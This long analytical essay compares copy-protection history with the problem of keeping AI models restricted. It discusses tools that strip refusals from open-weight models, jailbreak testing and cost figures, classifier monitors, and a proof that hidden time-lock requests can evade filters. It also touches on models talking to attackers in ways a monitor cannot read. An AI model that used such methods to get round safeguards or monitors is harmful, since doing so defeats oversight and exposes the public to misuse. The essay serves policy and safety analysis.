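The DVD industry tried to get DeCSS off the internet soon after it appeared. Andrew Bunner posted the program on his website in October 1999 and refused a demand from the DVD Copy Control Association to remove it, according to Stanford CIS's *Free Speech Challenge to Trade Secret Injunction Rejected in California DeCSS Case* (2003). The association sued him for misusing a trade secret. A California court ordered him not to post the program but would not forbid him from linking to other sites that had it.

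Film studios also sued the people behind 2600.com, a hacker site. In *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Reimerdes* (2000), the federal court in Manhattan barred them from posting DeCSS and, after the trial, from linking to it. The program disappeared from the site, but people republished it in haiku, on T-shirts and in a film where the code scrolled up the screen, according to The Tech's *In Web Uproar, DVD Antipiracy Code Spreads Wildly* (2007).

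In 2004, the month after the association dropped its case against Bunner, a California appeals court ruled that the order against him had been a mistake. The court found that by the time the association asked for the order, DeCSS was already so widespread that CSS might no longer have been a trade secret (Los Angeles Times, 2004). *California Appellate Court Rules DeCSS Ban Unlawful*, a legal summary by DWW, attributes this to the rapid republication and says the original posting alone would not have been enough.

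The next fight was over a key to AACS, a newer encryption scheme used on high-definition discs. In February 2007 a hacker extracted the key, a 16-byte number, from his playback software and posted it online. The scheme's licensing body began sending legal letters to websites in April, but The Tech reports that few people noticed until news of the letters reached Digg, a site with 16 million readers a month where users voted on news stories. Digg had also received a letter and deleted posts about the key, so its users filled the front page with them. The company gave up deleting them that evening. A musician sang the number in a video that was played more than 45,000 times.

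Freedom to Tinker's *Why the 09ers Are So Upset* questioned the logic of the letters, arguing that if the industry could not stop people from sharing unlocked high-definition films of more than a gigabyte, it had no hope of stopping them from sharing a 16-byte key. But it also said that publishing the key had almost no effect on piracy, because using it took skill and there were easier ways to get the same films. The attempt to suppress the key failed completely, but this probably cost the studios very little.

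AACS was also partly renewable, meaning its operators could replace broken protection after release. As with CSS, they could block a leaked key on future discs but not on existing ones, and Princeton CITP's *AACS* (2007) points out that they first had to know which key had leaked. The premise about recall therefore held for existing discs, but the operators could partly repair the system.

Meta's LLaMA language models were far larger than a disc key, but by 2023 even files that size were not very hard to share. The largest version had 65 billion weights, which take up about 130 gigabytes at two bytes each. Meta began offering LLaMA to approved researchers on 24 February 2023. *Runaway LLaMA* reports that a BitTorrent link to the whole package appeared on the message board 4chan a week later. People soon put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face, and CyberScoop found several torrents of the model.

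Meta responded with takedown requests. In its request to GitHub, Meta (2023) named one repository, or project page, and alleged that most of users' copies of it also infringed its rights. GitHub applied the request to the whole network of 403 repositories. On Hugging Face, osanseviero posted a public notice, *Legal issue(s)*, that Meta wanted another copy removed. Meta could send such requests to companies that stored files or links, but BitTorrent users pass pieces of a file directly to one another.

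In June 2023 the two leaders of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023) wrote to Meta that open models such as LLaMA would "always be available to bad actors" once released. They added that a company that runs its model centrally could update it in response to abuse.

LLaMA is good evidence that models spread easily and are hard to recall, but whoever passed on the file didn't have to bypass any protection, and the senators complained that the model had few restrictions in the first place. Meta also soon stopped trying to contain its models, releasing Llama 2 under a fairly permissive licence that July.

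### How altered models spread

Michigan Public's May 2026 count of over 6,000 abliterated models covers only one family of methods for removing refusals. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) also covers other methods and traces how the resulting models spread. The researchers searched Hugging Face for models published between January 2024 and early March 2026 whose makers had deliberately removed the refusals, and found 3,471 originals and 8,164 compressed copies, about 2.4 per original. Compression stores each weight less precisely so that a model fits on an ordinary computer. The totals are approximate because an AI model sorted the results without human validation. They also count repositories, some of which may contain the same weights.

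Altering models and repackaging them are largely separate activities. Only 24 percent of the accounts that produced altered models also redistributed them. Other people made about 1,800 compressed copies of one account's 192 originals. 10a Labs saw no sign that producers and redistributors coordinated. Redistributors used publicly available models, and some accepted requests. This closely resembles the darknet described in the 2002 paper, in which people copy things because they can and because someone wants them.

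Copies also reach other sites. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) identified 11,598 models on Hugging Face that lacked effective safeguards, and found that 33 percent had spread to five other platforms. When a small sample was tested with harmful prompts, compressed models answered without refusing 68 percent of the time, almost as often as the models they came from (72 percent).

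Until late 2025, removing a model's refusals required a working knowledge of its internals. A free program called Heretic then automated this. According to Michigan Public, it takes two lines of instructions and can finish in a few minutes. 10a Labs counted about 89 new altered models a month in the 22 months before Heretic's release and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after. The number of accounts producing them rose from roughly 640 to more than 1,055.

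Heretic is more like DeCSS than an unlocked film, because it gives people a tool for breaking a restriction. It is also much more general than DeCSS, which worked on only one encryption scheme. A single account used Heretic on 72 families of models in 79 days. "Break once, break everywhere" therefore applies unusually broadly to refusal training, because a method that works on one developer's models often works on another's.

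Abliterated models still refuse some harmful prompts. In tests by Lin and colleagues, they answered 68 percent of them, up from 12.5 percent for the original models. CTC Sentinel adds that abliteration's effect on the largest models is uncertain and that it often makes a model perform worse.

### What is known about use

Download figures are a poor guide to how many people want a model without refusals. The models that Lin and colleagues identified averaged 15,461 downloads each, and 25 had more than a million, but only about 8 percent had more than 10,000. The most popular, with almost 20 million, was Mistral-7B-v0.1, a base model released without refusal training, so nobody had removed a restriction from it. One person or program can also download the same model many times.

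Software built on the models gives slightly better evidence. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub that used or recommended an altered model. It classed 25 percent as explicitly malicious, meaning they were designed for purposes such as fraud, hacking or writing malware. The rest could serve legitimate or harmful purposes, and general chatbots were the largest category. Together the applications had about 11,600 stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like or want to follow. That is an average of seven each, so most had attracted little attention.

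People created about 30 of these applications a month in mid-2024 and 140 to 188 a month by late 2025, but the rise began to speed up before Heretic appeared. 10a Labs links it to the arrival of easier ways to install and run models. A larger supply of altered models does not seem to increase use by itself.

There is direct evidence of criminal interest. Lin and colleagues identified 52 web services that ran on models without effective safeguards, and 32 related listings on three underground forums. The main uses on the forums were erotic role-play, malicious code and help with hacking. GPT-J, an early open model, reportedly powered WormGPT, a chatbot marketed to criminals.

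Evidence about individual users is mostly anecdotal. Michigan Public reports that a person in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have researched explosives with an "uncensored" AI. On a cybercrime forum, someone recommended Heretic to a user who wanted AI to make scam calls. The models run on people's own computers, so developers cannot see what users ask them. No one has yet measured how much harm altered models have caused, or how much of it would have happened anyway with a search engine or a model that never refused.

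### Model hosts as a point of control

DeCSS, the disc key and LLaMA are famous partly because suppression failed, but Biddle and colleagues recorded cases where it worked. In the late 1990s, people shared music from central web servers, often at universities and companies. Copyright owners sent letters to the operators, and the sites soon disappeared from the mainstream.

Napster, which started in 1999, avoided that weakness by leaving the music on users' own computers, but it kept a central index. Courts first ordered the company to block certain searches and then to police the whole network. Users left as the choice of music shrank. Gnutella, a later network, had no central index, but a tiny fraction of its users supplied most of the files, and lawyers could identify them. Biddle and colleagues expected any network that let strangers search everything to keep facing severe legal setbacks.

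Hugging Face is centralised, much as Napster was. It stores altered models, delivers them to users and lets people search for them. Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* (2026) quotes a description of it as the dominant host for open-source AI. Supply is also concentrated within the site. Three accounts made 52 percent of the compressed copies counted by 10a Labs, which calls redistribution the narrowest point in the chain.

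Hugging Face has made little use of this position. Lin and colleagues found that it acted on altered models only after users reported them, and that of the altered models they identified, it had labelled about 17 percent as unsuitable for all audiences. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) criticised a near absence of safeguards on the site's interactive demonstrations. The group tried to make a picture of an AI-generated woman topless with nine leading image-editing tools there, and succeeded with seven. The company can remove models, as it did with GPT-4chan, a chatbot trained on posts from an extremist section of 4chan. Pressure on it to act may grow. The EU and Britain are moving to ban apps that "nudify" people, and in August 2026 Hugging Face agreed to a takeover by Nvidia, a much larger company with more to lose from a legal fight.

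A purge would probably move some models elsewhere. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that after payment processors forced another host, Civitai, to ban image models of real people, users organised an archiving effort on Discord and uploaded the models to Hugging Face. One of the three largest redistributors in 10a Labs' study has since disappeared from Hugging Face, but 10a Labs says copies of its 936 models persist elsewhere. Michigan Public reports that Heretic's developer was working to keep the tool available in case hosts took abliterated models down.

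Still, Civitai's users had advance warning and another large host to go to. Lin and colleagues found a third of their models on five other platforms. If Hugging Face removed the other two-thirds without notice, some might become hard to find.

Napster is an imperfect precedent for two reasons. First, its appeal depended on a huge library because people wanted many different songs, whereas someone who wants help with a crime may need only one capable model. Biddle and colleagues expected that even disconnected groups of friends would easily keep the most popular works in circulation. Second, a host that deleted every altered model would still offer the originals, and anyone who downloaded one could remove its refusals with an automated tool. To prevent this, the host would have to remove the tool from circulation or stop carrying open-weight models altogether. Copyright owners, by contrast,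 wanted Napster to stop sharing the songs themselves.

Hosts therefore have more power over casual use than over determined misuse. The growth in applications followed ease of installation, which suggests many users choose what is convenient. Making altered models harder to find and run could considerably reduce the number of people who use them, but it would do little to stop someone who already has the original weights and a reason to spend an evening altering them.

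### Weights that few people hold

The darknet model applies only to works that sellers distribute to thousands or millions of practically anonymous people. Biddle and colleagues excluded military, industrial and personal secrets because few people normally have copies of them.

The weights of a hosted model resemble an industrial secret. Users receive answers, while the weights stay with the developer and perhaps a few partners that run the servers. A hundred million people could use the model without any of them having a file to share, so the size of the audience is no longer a reason to assume that some members of the public will obtain a copyable version.

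A leak becomes much more likely as more people have the file. Suppose each recipient of a model's weights has an independent 1 in 200 chance of leaking them. The chance of at least one leak is about 10 percent with 20 recipients and more than 99 percent with 1,000. Meta approved LLaMA's recipients case by case and made them agree to a non-commercial licence, but the model still leaked within about a week. The senators asked Meta how many researchers it had approved.

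Secrecy protects a model's weights only until the first copy leaks. If someone stole and published the weights of a hosted model, the weights could spread as LLaMA's did, and the developer would be no better able to recall them than Meta was.

Users of a hosted model can also share ways around its restrictions. The 2002 paper describes a similar problem in satellite television, where millions of homes may need the same decryption key at once. Broadcasters changed the key every few seconds so that a leaked one would soon be useless, but this worked only if they changed keys faster than people could pass them on. A jailbreak prompt is as easy to share as a key, and its usefulness to others also depends on how quickly the provider can block it.

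## Restrictions that stay on the provider's servers

Unlike a DVD, a satellite decoder depends on a signal that the broadcaster continues to control. Pay-television companies could therefore replace a broken protection while people were using it, and even disable the equipment that had broken it. Providers of hosted AI models have more of this ability than any broadcaster had. Their users never hold the weights, so the first premise of the argument fails. The provider can also change or withdraw the model at any time, so the fourth premise fails too. It is less clear whether people will keep finding ways around the restrictions, and how much that matters if the provider closes each one a week later.

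### DirecTV and the pirated cards

Satellite signals reach households whether or not they pay. DirecTV, an American operator, scrambled its channels and gave each subscriber a smart card, a plastic card with a small processor. The card computed the current decryption key from messages in the broadcast and stored a list of the channels the household had paid for. By the late 1990s pirates were rewriting the cards' memory and selling altered cards that opened every channel.

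A card had to accept updates from the satellite to keep working. According to an account that circulated on the technology site Slashdot, DirecTV spent months broadcasting small pieces of code that seemed useless. Pirates copied the pieces onto their cards because a card without them lost the picture. On 21 January 2001, a week before the Super Bowl, the pieces formed a working program. DirecTV used it to find altered cards and write to a part of their memory that could be written only once. The bytes spelled "GAME OVER", according to the same account.

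Some pirates got disabled cards working again with extra circuitry, and others moved to the next type of card, which they had also learned to alter. DirecTV then replaced the cards in subscribers' homes, and by 2004 it had stopped sending the signal that the older ones needed. Pirates had no comparable public success with the newer cards. DirecTV prevailed after several defeats, but it had to mail new cards to millions of homes, whereas an AI provider only has to change software on its own machines.

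### Games that need a server

A server protects a product only if it does something the user cannot easily replace. Electronic Arts required players of *SimCity* (2013) to stay connected, and the game's developers said the company's servers did a significant share of its calculations. Within two weeks a player had altered the game to run without the servers, which he or she could do because the city ran on the player's computer. The company released an official offline mode the following year.

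Blizzard divided the work differently in *World of Warcraft* (2004). Its servers control the monsters and track what every character owns, while the player's copy mainly draws the scene. Someone who deleted the connection check would be left with an empty world. Enthusiasts who wanted to play without Blizzard had to write their own server, partly by studying the messages the real one sent. The operators of Nostalrius, the best-known imitation, claimed about 150,000 active players when they closed it in 2016 under threat of legal action.

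A hosted model is much closer to *World of Warcraft*, since the provider's servers do all the computation behind an answer. Unless someone leaks the weights, a user who wants to escape the restrictions has to get the real server to produce restricted content or build an imitation of it.

### Logs, bans and patches

The provider of a hosted model can observe failed attempts to get around its restrictions as well as successful ones. For its GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI describes a fast classifier that checks whether a conversation touches on dangerous biology or hacking, and a slower reasoning model that judges the flagged conversations and blocks high-risk answers. On deliberately difficult test cases, the combined system caught 94.8 percent of the high-risk biology material and 80.6 percent of the high-risk cybersecurity material. Accounts that keep triggering the system may face closer review,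 tighter limits or a ban.

Bans can make repeated attempts much less likely to succeed. Suppose each attempt has a chance p of succeeding and a separate chance b of getting the account closed, and the attacker keeps trying until one of these happens. The chance that success comes first is p/(p + b). If p is 1 in 1,000 and b is 1 in 50, that chance is just under 5 percent. Without bans, the attacker would be nearly certain to succeed eventually. An attacker who could keep opening new accounts would need about 21 on average. The effect of bans therefore depends heavily on how hard it is to open an account, which is one reason OpenAI reserves its models' most sensitive hacking abilities for people and organisations it has verified.

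A provider can't patch a jailbreak until it learns that the jailbreak exists, and bans don't fix this weakness. DirecTV could buy pirated cards and take them apart, but a criminal with a working jailbreak has good reason to keep it secret. Friendly researchers don't always report what they find either. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) argues that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know of it, but that researchers have no safe and reliable way to tell them.

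### The withdrawal of Fable 5

A dramatic test of a provider's power to recall a model came in June 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the fullest first-hand account. On 9 June the company released two versions of one model. Mythos 5, which could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, went to a small number of trusted partners for defensive work. Fable 5 went on general release with stronger safeguards, including classifiers that Anthropic had deliberately set to block many requests that were probably harmless.

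Outside testers had already tried to get around the restrictions. SC Media reports that UK AISI found a way within a few hours, but it worked only for single questions about finding and exploiting flaws. After about two days, the institute had extended it to tasks with several steps, though not to complete, long-running attacks. UK AISI cautioned that these were interim results from a compressed testing period. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak, which works across a whole class of requests.

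Researchers at Amazon then reported a way past the safeguards. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, reproduces both sides' statements about what followed. David Sacks, whom Mowshowitz took to be speaking for the administration, said officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and Amodei had refused. Anthropic received an export-control order at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic employees. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off every customer.

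The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. In its statement that day, Anthropic said the technique had found a few minor, known flaws. It later added that in one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, but that every other model it tested could do the same, including its small Haiku 4.5. Sacks replied that neither the government nor the partner that had found the jailbreak considered it minor. He was concerned that anyone could have Mythos if the guardrails in front of it failed.

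Anthropic gave a copy of outside research on the bypass to the security expert Katie Moussouris. According to her account in CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, the researchers had asked Fable to review code with known flaws. It refused at first, but through a laborious manual process they got it to write scripts for testing repairs. Moussouris called this ordinary defensive work and said it was not a bypass. Dozens of security specialists signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions on the model.

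On the public evidence, Anthropic has the better case about this particular finding, since much weaker models could reproduce it. Sacks's general worry is harder to dismiss, because a harmless demonstration does not show how far other people might take the same technique.

Anthropic trained a new classifier with the government and says it blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The classifier also raises more false alarms during routine coding and debugging. When it blocks a request, the weaker Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic also reports that the Commerce Department's AI testing centre examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

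The 99 percent figure covers one technique that the company already knew about, so it can't be used to predict results against the next one. Mowshowitz had pointed out at the start that fixing one jailbreak would be easy but promising there would never be another would be impossible. Fable came back after a specific repair, while Anthropic was still saying that complete resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible for any model. This does not fit Goertzel's version, in which the government would let Fable back only if nobody could jailbreak it.

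The episode is decisive for the fourth premise. Anthropic withdrew a product from all its users almost at once and reissued it with a different safeguard less than three weeks later. Neither the DVD industry with its discs nor Meta with LLaMA could do anything similar.

### A scale for jailbreaks

The government and Anthropic had no common measure of jailbreak severity in June, which was part of the trouble. Anthropic has since drafted one with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The draft, called the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, scores a jailbreak on four criteria.

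| Criterion | What earns a high score |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | The results take even expert attackers well beyond their existing tools |
| Breadth | One technique works for many kinds of target and task |
| Ease of weaponization | Turning the technique into an attack takes little skill or effort |
| Discoverability | The technique is public or easy to find |

The four scores add up to a level between CJS-0 (informational) and CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers can raise the result if they think the formula understates the danger, but they cannot lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad or easy it is.

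Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw just before it became public in December 2021 would have been rated serious. The same jailbreak would be rated zero today because any security scanner can find the flaw.

If Anthropic's account is accurate, the Amazon technique would also be CJS-0. A critic could fairly object that the company whose model was in dispute wrote the first draft of the scale. A more general problem is that capability gain depends on what attackers can already get elsewhere, including from other companies' models, so every poorly guarded model on the market lowers the severity of a jailbreak in a well-guarded one. This makes sense as an estimate of the extra harm from one more failure, but it could also let each company excuse its own jailbreaks by pointing to everyone else's.

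### How much effort a jailbreak takes

UK AISI has tested the safeguards of leading models by posing as an attacker. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, UK AISI found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested, and the answers it extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. The second premise therefore looks as sound for hosted models as it did for open-weight ones.

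The work needed to break a model varied greatly. The institute compared two leading models released six months apart in 2024 and 2025, using requests about biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the earlier model with a publicly known technique. The later one took more than seven hours and required a new technique, a difference the institute put at 40-fold. The comparison covers only one pair of models, in one of the most heavily defended subjects. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) gives five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content.

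The later model was harder to break for reasons beyond its greater general ability. Across the models in a public attack competition, general ability explained only about 10 percent of the variation in resistance to attack (R² = 0.097). UK AISI attributes most of the difference to how much money and effort each company puts into its defences.

FAR.AI, a research non-profit, put a price on that difference in *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026). The team collected 67 jailbreak components, mostly from public sources, and combined them at random in 1,000 ways. An experienced tester chose another 500 combinations by judgement. The team tried the combinations on current flagship models, drawing on 360 harmful requests in five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more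 than 75 percent of the requests in at least one area. Trials on small samples eliminated most combinations before the full test.

| Model, July 2026 | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000, if one exists |
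| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000, if one exists |

The $14,000 figure comes from FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which stresses that the prices assume an attacker with FAR.AI's own tools. All four companies could have used the same published defences, so the gap suggests that two of them had not done enough. An attacker can also choose among providers, so a criminal whose question Fable 5 won't answer loses little if Grok 4.5 will answer it for $58 worth of searching.

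The zeros do not rule out working combinations. If none of 1,000 random combinations works, we can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 0.3 percent of all such combinations do. But there are more than 100 million possible combinations, so even 0.1 percent would be 100,000 jailbreaks. In a check against human judgements, the automated graders also missed 23.6 percent of real successes, while wrongly counting 2.3 percent of failed attacks as successes. If they missed successes at that rate throughout, a combination that worked on 90 percent of requests would register at about 69 percent, and the team would not have counted it as universal.

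The test also excluded attacks that adapt to the model's responses, which are the most likely to succeed against strong defences. UK AISI tried such attacks on GPT-5.6. According to OpenAI, the institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing before the launch, often within hours, and some of them allowed long tasks such as developing exploits. The testers had information that no criminal would have, including the exact wording of OpenAI's rules, live readings from the classifiers and the private reasoning of the model that judged their requests. GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 1,500 prepared attacks, but it is unknown how long it would resist attackers as skilled as the testers who lacked this inside information.

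OpenAI fixed the specific jailbreaks that UK AISI reported, but the institute expects to find similar ones. UK AISI had also developed a universal jailbreak for the earlier GPT-5.5 in six hours, according to The Decoder, and a configuration problem then prevented it from verifying OpenAI's final fix.

OpenAI also searched for jailbreaks automatically, using the equivalent of about 80 years of computing on one Nvidia A100 chip. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0 percent of a set of hacking tasks under the best jailbreak the search found, almost the same as the 83.6 percent it solved without a jailbreak. With the safeguards on, the attack's success rate was 10 percent at first and zero after further repairs. The zero applies to an attack OpenAI had already studied, much like the 99 percent for Fable's new classifier.

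Attackers can also automate their work. In February 2026 UK AISI announced a technique that automatically generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes the institute's testers sending thousands of automated prompts to an unnamed system until it gave them a recipe for a lethal mixture. On a hosted model, every prompt passes through the provider's machines, which makes such a search much riskier for a criminal using ordinary accounts than for a government laboratory with permission or someone attacking an open-weight model at home.

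The newest figures favour the defenders. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that its next model, Astra, refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of hacking jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, so Astra failed about a fifth as often. OpenAI ran the tests itself, and they measured only the model's own refusals, before any classifier acts. OpenAI also made Astra more cautious with accounts that it considers risky, which a seller of discs could not do with customers it distrusted. Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, was until recently pessimistic about such defences, according to The Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*

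### What an outside filter cannot catch

Better classifiers may keep making jailbreaks harder, but there is a mathematical reason to doubt that filtering alone can ever stop them all. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) consider a filter that sits outside a model and checks each prompt before the model receives it. The filter must let ordinary prompts through and stop those that lead to harm. The paper also assumes that the filter runs faster than the model, since a provider with a trustworthy filter as powerful as the model could use the filter in the model's place.

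Their proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to set but slow to solve. The setter multiplies two prime numbers to get N and picks a number of steps t. The solution is the remainder when 2 raised to the power 2ᵗ is divided by N. Someone who knows the primes can take a shortcut, but someone who knows only N has to start with 2 and square it t times in a row, taking the remainder after each step.

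If N = 77 (7 × 11) and t = 10, the slow route takes ten squarings. Whoever set the puzzle can instead divide the exponent, 2¹⁰ or 1,024, by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60 and keep the remainder, 4. The solution is 2⁴ = 16. Real puzzles use primes so large that nobody knows a practical way to recover them from N.

In the proof, an attacker locks a harmful request inside a time-lock puzzle and hides the puzzle in innocent-looking text. A language model chooses partly at random among likely words, so the attacker can use the puzzle's random-looking data to make those choices instead. A model built to recognise the scheme recovers the puzzle, solves it and follows the request. A filter that runs much faster than the model does not have time to solve the puzzle, so it cannot tell the prompt from a harmless one. Ball and colleagues prove that if time-lock puzzles exist, for any sufficiently varied source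 of innocent prompts there are a model and an attacker that defeat every such filter.

They also prove a version of this result for filters that check answers. It holds even if the filter has more computing power than the model, but only where the harm in an answer is hard to recognise. A business plan that subtly steers a company away from certain kinds of customer might qualify, but a recipe for a well-known poison would not.

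Like the obfuscation theorem of Barak and his colleagues, this one relies on a specially built case. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that their model is contrived, and no provider would knowingly build it, but they argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often mattered in practice. UK AISI describes a less contrived danger based on the same imbalance, in which an attacker and a capable model communicate in a language that a weaker monitoring model does not understand.

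The proof also leaves out much of what a provider can do. It covers filters that don't look inside the model, but a provider can look inside its own. OpenAI's classifiers for its larger GPT-5.6 models read the model's internal activity while it runs. A monitor of this kind might notice a hidden request once the model has unlocked it, though nobody has proved that it always would. The proof also doesn't account for the provider's ability to suspend accounts or study what went wrong after an attack.

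### What can be watched can be recorded

Even a provider with perfect filters has to give users the answers it approves. Film studios met the same limit and named it the analog hole. A player can keep a film encrypted until it reaches the screen, but the screen has to emit light and the speakers have to make sound, and a camera can record both. The copy may be worse than the original, but it has no copy protection. A bill introduced in Congress in 2005 would have required recording devices to obey a hidden mark in analog video signals, but it never passed.

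A provider also can't take back a jailbroken answer. If a user extracts working instructions for an attack, a later patch stops the next person from getting them but leaves the first copy untouched. Renewability therefore protects against repeated misuse far better than against a single disaster. DirecTV didn't have this problem, because a household that watched free films for a year did the company limited harm.

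A camera in a cinema can record a whole film in one showing, but a single user's conversations capture only a tiny part of what a model can do. A developer can capture far more through distillation, which involves sending a stronger model a large number of prompts, saving the answers and training another model to respond in the same way. This is close to how enthusiasts reconstructed Blizzard's server from its messages.

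The copy is imperfect, and halving its error takes four times as many answers under the bound on copying that Cheng and colleagues proved.

Filters against dangerous requests do little here, because each prompt can be an ordinary question about mathematics or code. The provider has to detect the pattern across accounts. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese laboratories DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer might reach.

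Governments then took up the dispute. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. In talks that July, Chinese officials had defended it as a standard technique, according to the Reuters report *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). An American official told Reuters that Washington saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

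Distillation gets around a provider's restrictions without disabling them. The classifiers, logs and bans stay on the provider's servers, and the new model refuses only what its own developer trains it to refuse. The new model does not automatically gain the dangerous abilities that the provider withheld, since the provider never sent out those answers, but general skill in science or programming may make them easier to add. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba have all published the weights of capable models. Once a distilled model's weights are published, users control both the model and any restrictions built into it, and nobody can recall it.

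## Whether delay counts as success

Anyone could download DeCSS by the end of 1999, yet films on DVD continued to sell better than the studios had expected. Biddle and colleagues used DVD encryption as their standard example of weak protection, but in the same paper they counted it among the commercial successes of DRM. Whether a restriction fails because someone will eventually break it therefore depends on how failure is defined. A seller can define it financially, and a restriction can earn back its cost before anyone breaks it.

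### The first weeks on sale

A big-budget game earns much of its revenue soon after release. Some early buyers would take a free copy if they could get one, but will pay rather than wait. In PC Gamer's *The state of PC piracy in 2016*, the developer Rami Ismail described the choice as "do you want to play now, or do you want to play free?" and said that DRM exists to persuade people not to wait for the crack.

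Suppose a game's sales halve every two weeks. After t weeks, the share of its lifetime sales still to come is 2^(−t/2). If a crack at that point costs the publisher a share c of all later sales, the total loss is c × 2^(−t/2) of lifetime sales. The last column below assumes that c is 20 percent and that the game would earn $50 million if nobody cracked it.

| When the crack appears | Share of lifetime sales lost | Loss on a $50 million game |
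|---|---|---|
| Day one | c | $10 million |
| After 2 weeks | c/2 | $5 million |
| After 6 weeks | c/8 | $1.25 million |
| After 12 weeks | c/64 | About $156,000 |

In this example, the first week of protection is worth about $2.9 million and the twelfth about $65,000. A publisher could sensibly pay a lot for protection that it expects to fail within three months. But this depends on how steeply sales fall. If a game sold at a steady rate for five years, a crack after 12 weeks would still cost the publisher almost the full c.

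### What Denuvo is worth to a publisher

Denuvo is the best-known lock of this kind for PC games. It adds checks to a game's code that are hard to find and remove. In a study for the journal *Entertainment Computing*, William Volckmann, an economist at the University of North Carolina, estimated how much revenue Denuvo protects.

According to KitGuru's *Study shows Denuvo is only effective up to 12 weeks after release*, Volckmann analysed 86 Denuvo games released on Steam, an online shop for PC games, between September 2014 and the end of 2022. Because most publishers don't disclose their sales, he estimated the relative decline in sales after a crack from the number of new user reviews and, for single-player games, the average number of people playing.

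Comparing games cracked early with games cracked late would be misleading if crackers tended to choose the most popular games first. Volckmann looked for such a pattern and found none. Price and user ratings did not predict how soon a game would be cracked, according to heise online's *Games*, and TechSpot reports the same for popularity and genre. He could therefore treat the timing of cracks as close to random and attribute the extra fall in sales after a crack to the crack itself.

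Once a crack was available, it reduced a game's weekly revenue by about 19 percent on average. A crack in the week of release reduced total revenue by about 20 percent. App2Top reports a loss of 5 percent for a crack after six weeks and almost nothing after 12. The loss falls more slowly than in the illustration, where it is 20 percent for a crack on day one and 2.5 percent for a crack in week six. Volckmann's figures fit a game whose sales halve about every three weeks.

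Most of the games were not cracked in the first 12 weeks. That probably explains why TechSpot says Denuvo protected an average of 15 percent of revenue, while heise online reports a median of 20 percent. The typical game kept the full 20 percent, and a minority that were cracked early pulled the average down.

Volckmann compared Denuvo games only with one another, so his estimate leaves out people who refuse to buy any game that uses Denuvo, an objection commenters raised on Slashdot's *The True Cost of Game Piracy*. The estimate also covers revenue, not profit, so it omits what publishers pay for Denuvo, which Ismail said was too much for small teams. Even so, the study is good evidence that a temporary lock can be worth having. Volckmann saw little justification for keeping Denuvo beyond three months, because it can cause technical problems and players generally dislike it. Some publishers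 remove it, but KitGuru says most of them wait about a year.

### Denuvo's difficult year

Volckmann's data end in 2022, and Denuvo has since become easier to defeat. Van der Sar's *Denuvo Sues Game Cracker ‘voices38’ for Bypassing its Anti-Tamper DRM* describes a wave of bypasses in early 2026 that let people play protected games on the day of release without paying. The bypasses use a hypervisor, a layer of software that runs underneath the operating system. PCGamesN's *Denuvo dealt major blow* reports that crackers claimed to have bypassed every Denuvo game except those for virtual-reality headsets. Irdeto promised updated versions for the affected games.

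In the illustration, a crack on day one costs the publisher the full c. But c is probably smaller for a hypervisor bypass than for an ordinary crack, because users have to switch off Windows security features to run the bypass. Anyone unwilling to do that still has to buy the game or wait for a safer crack.

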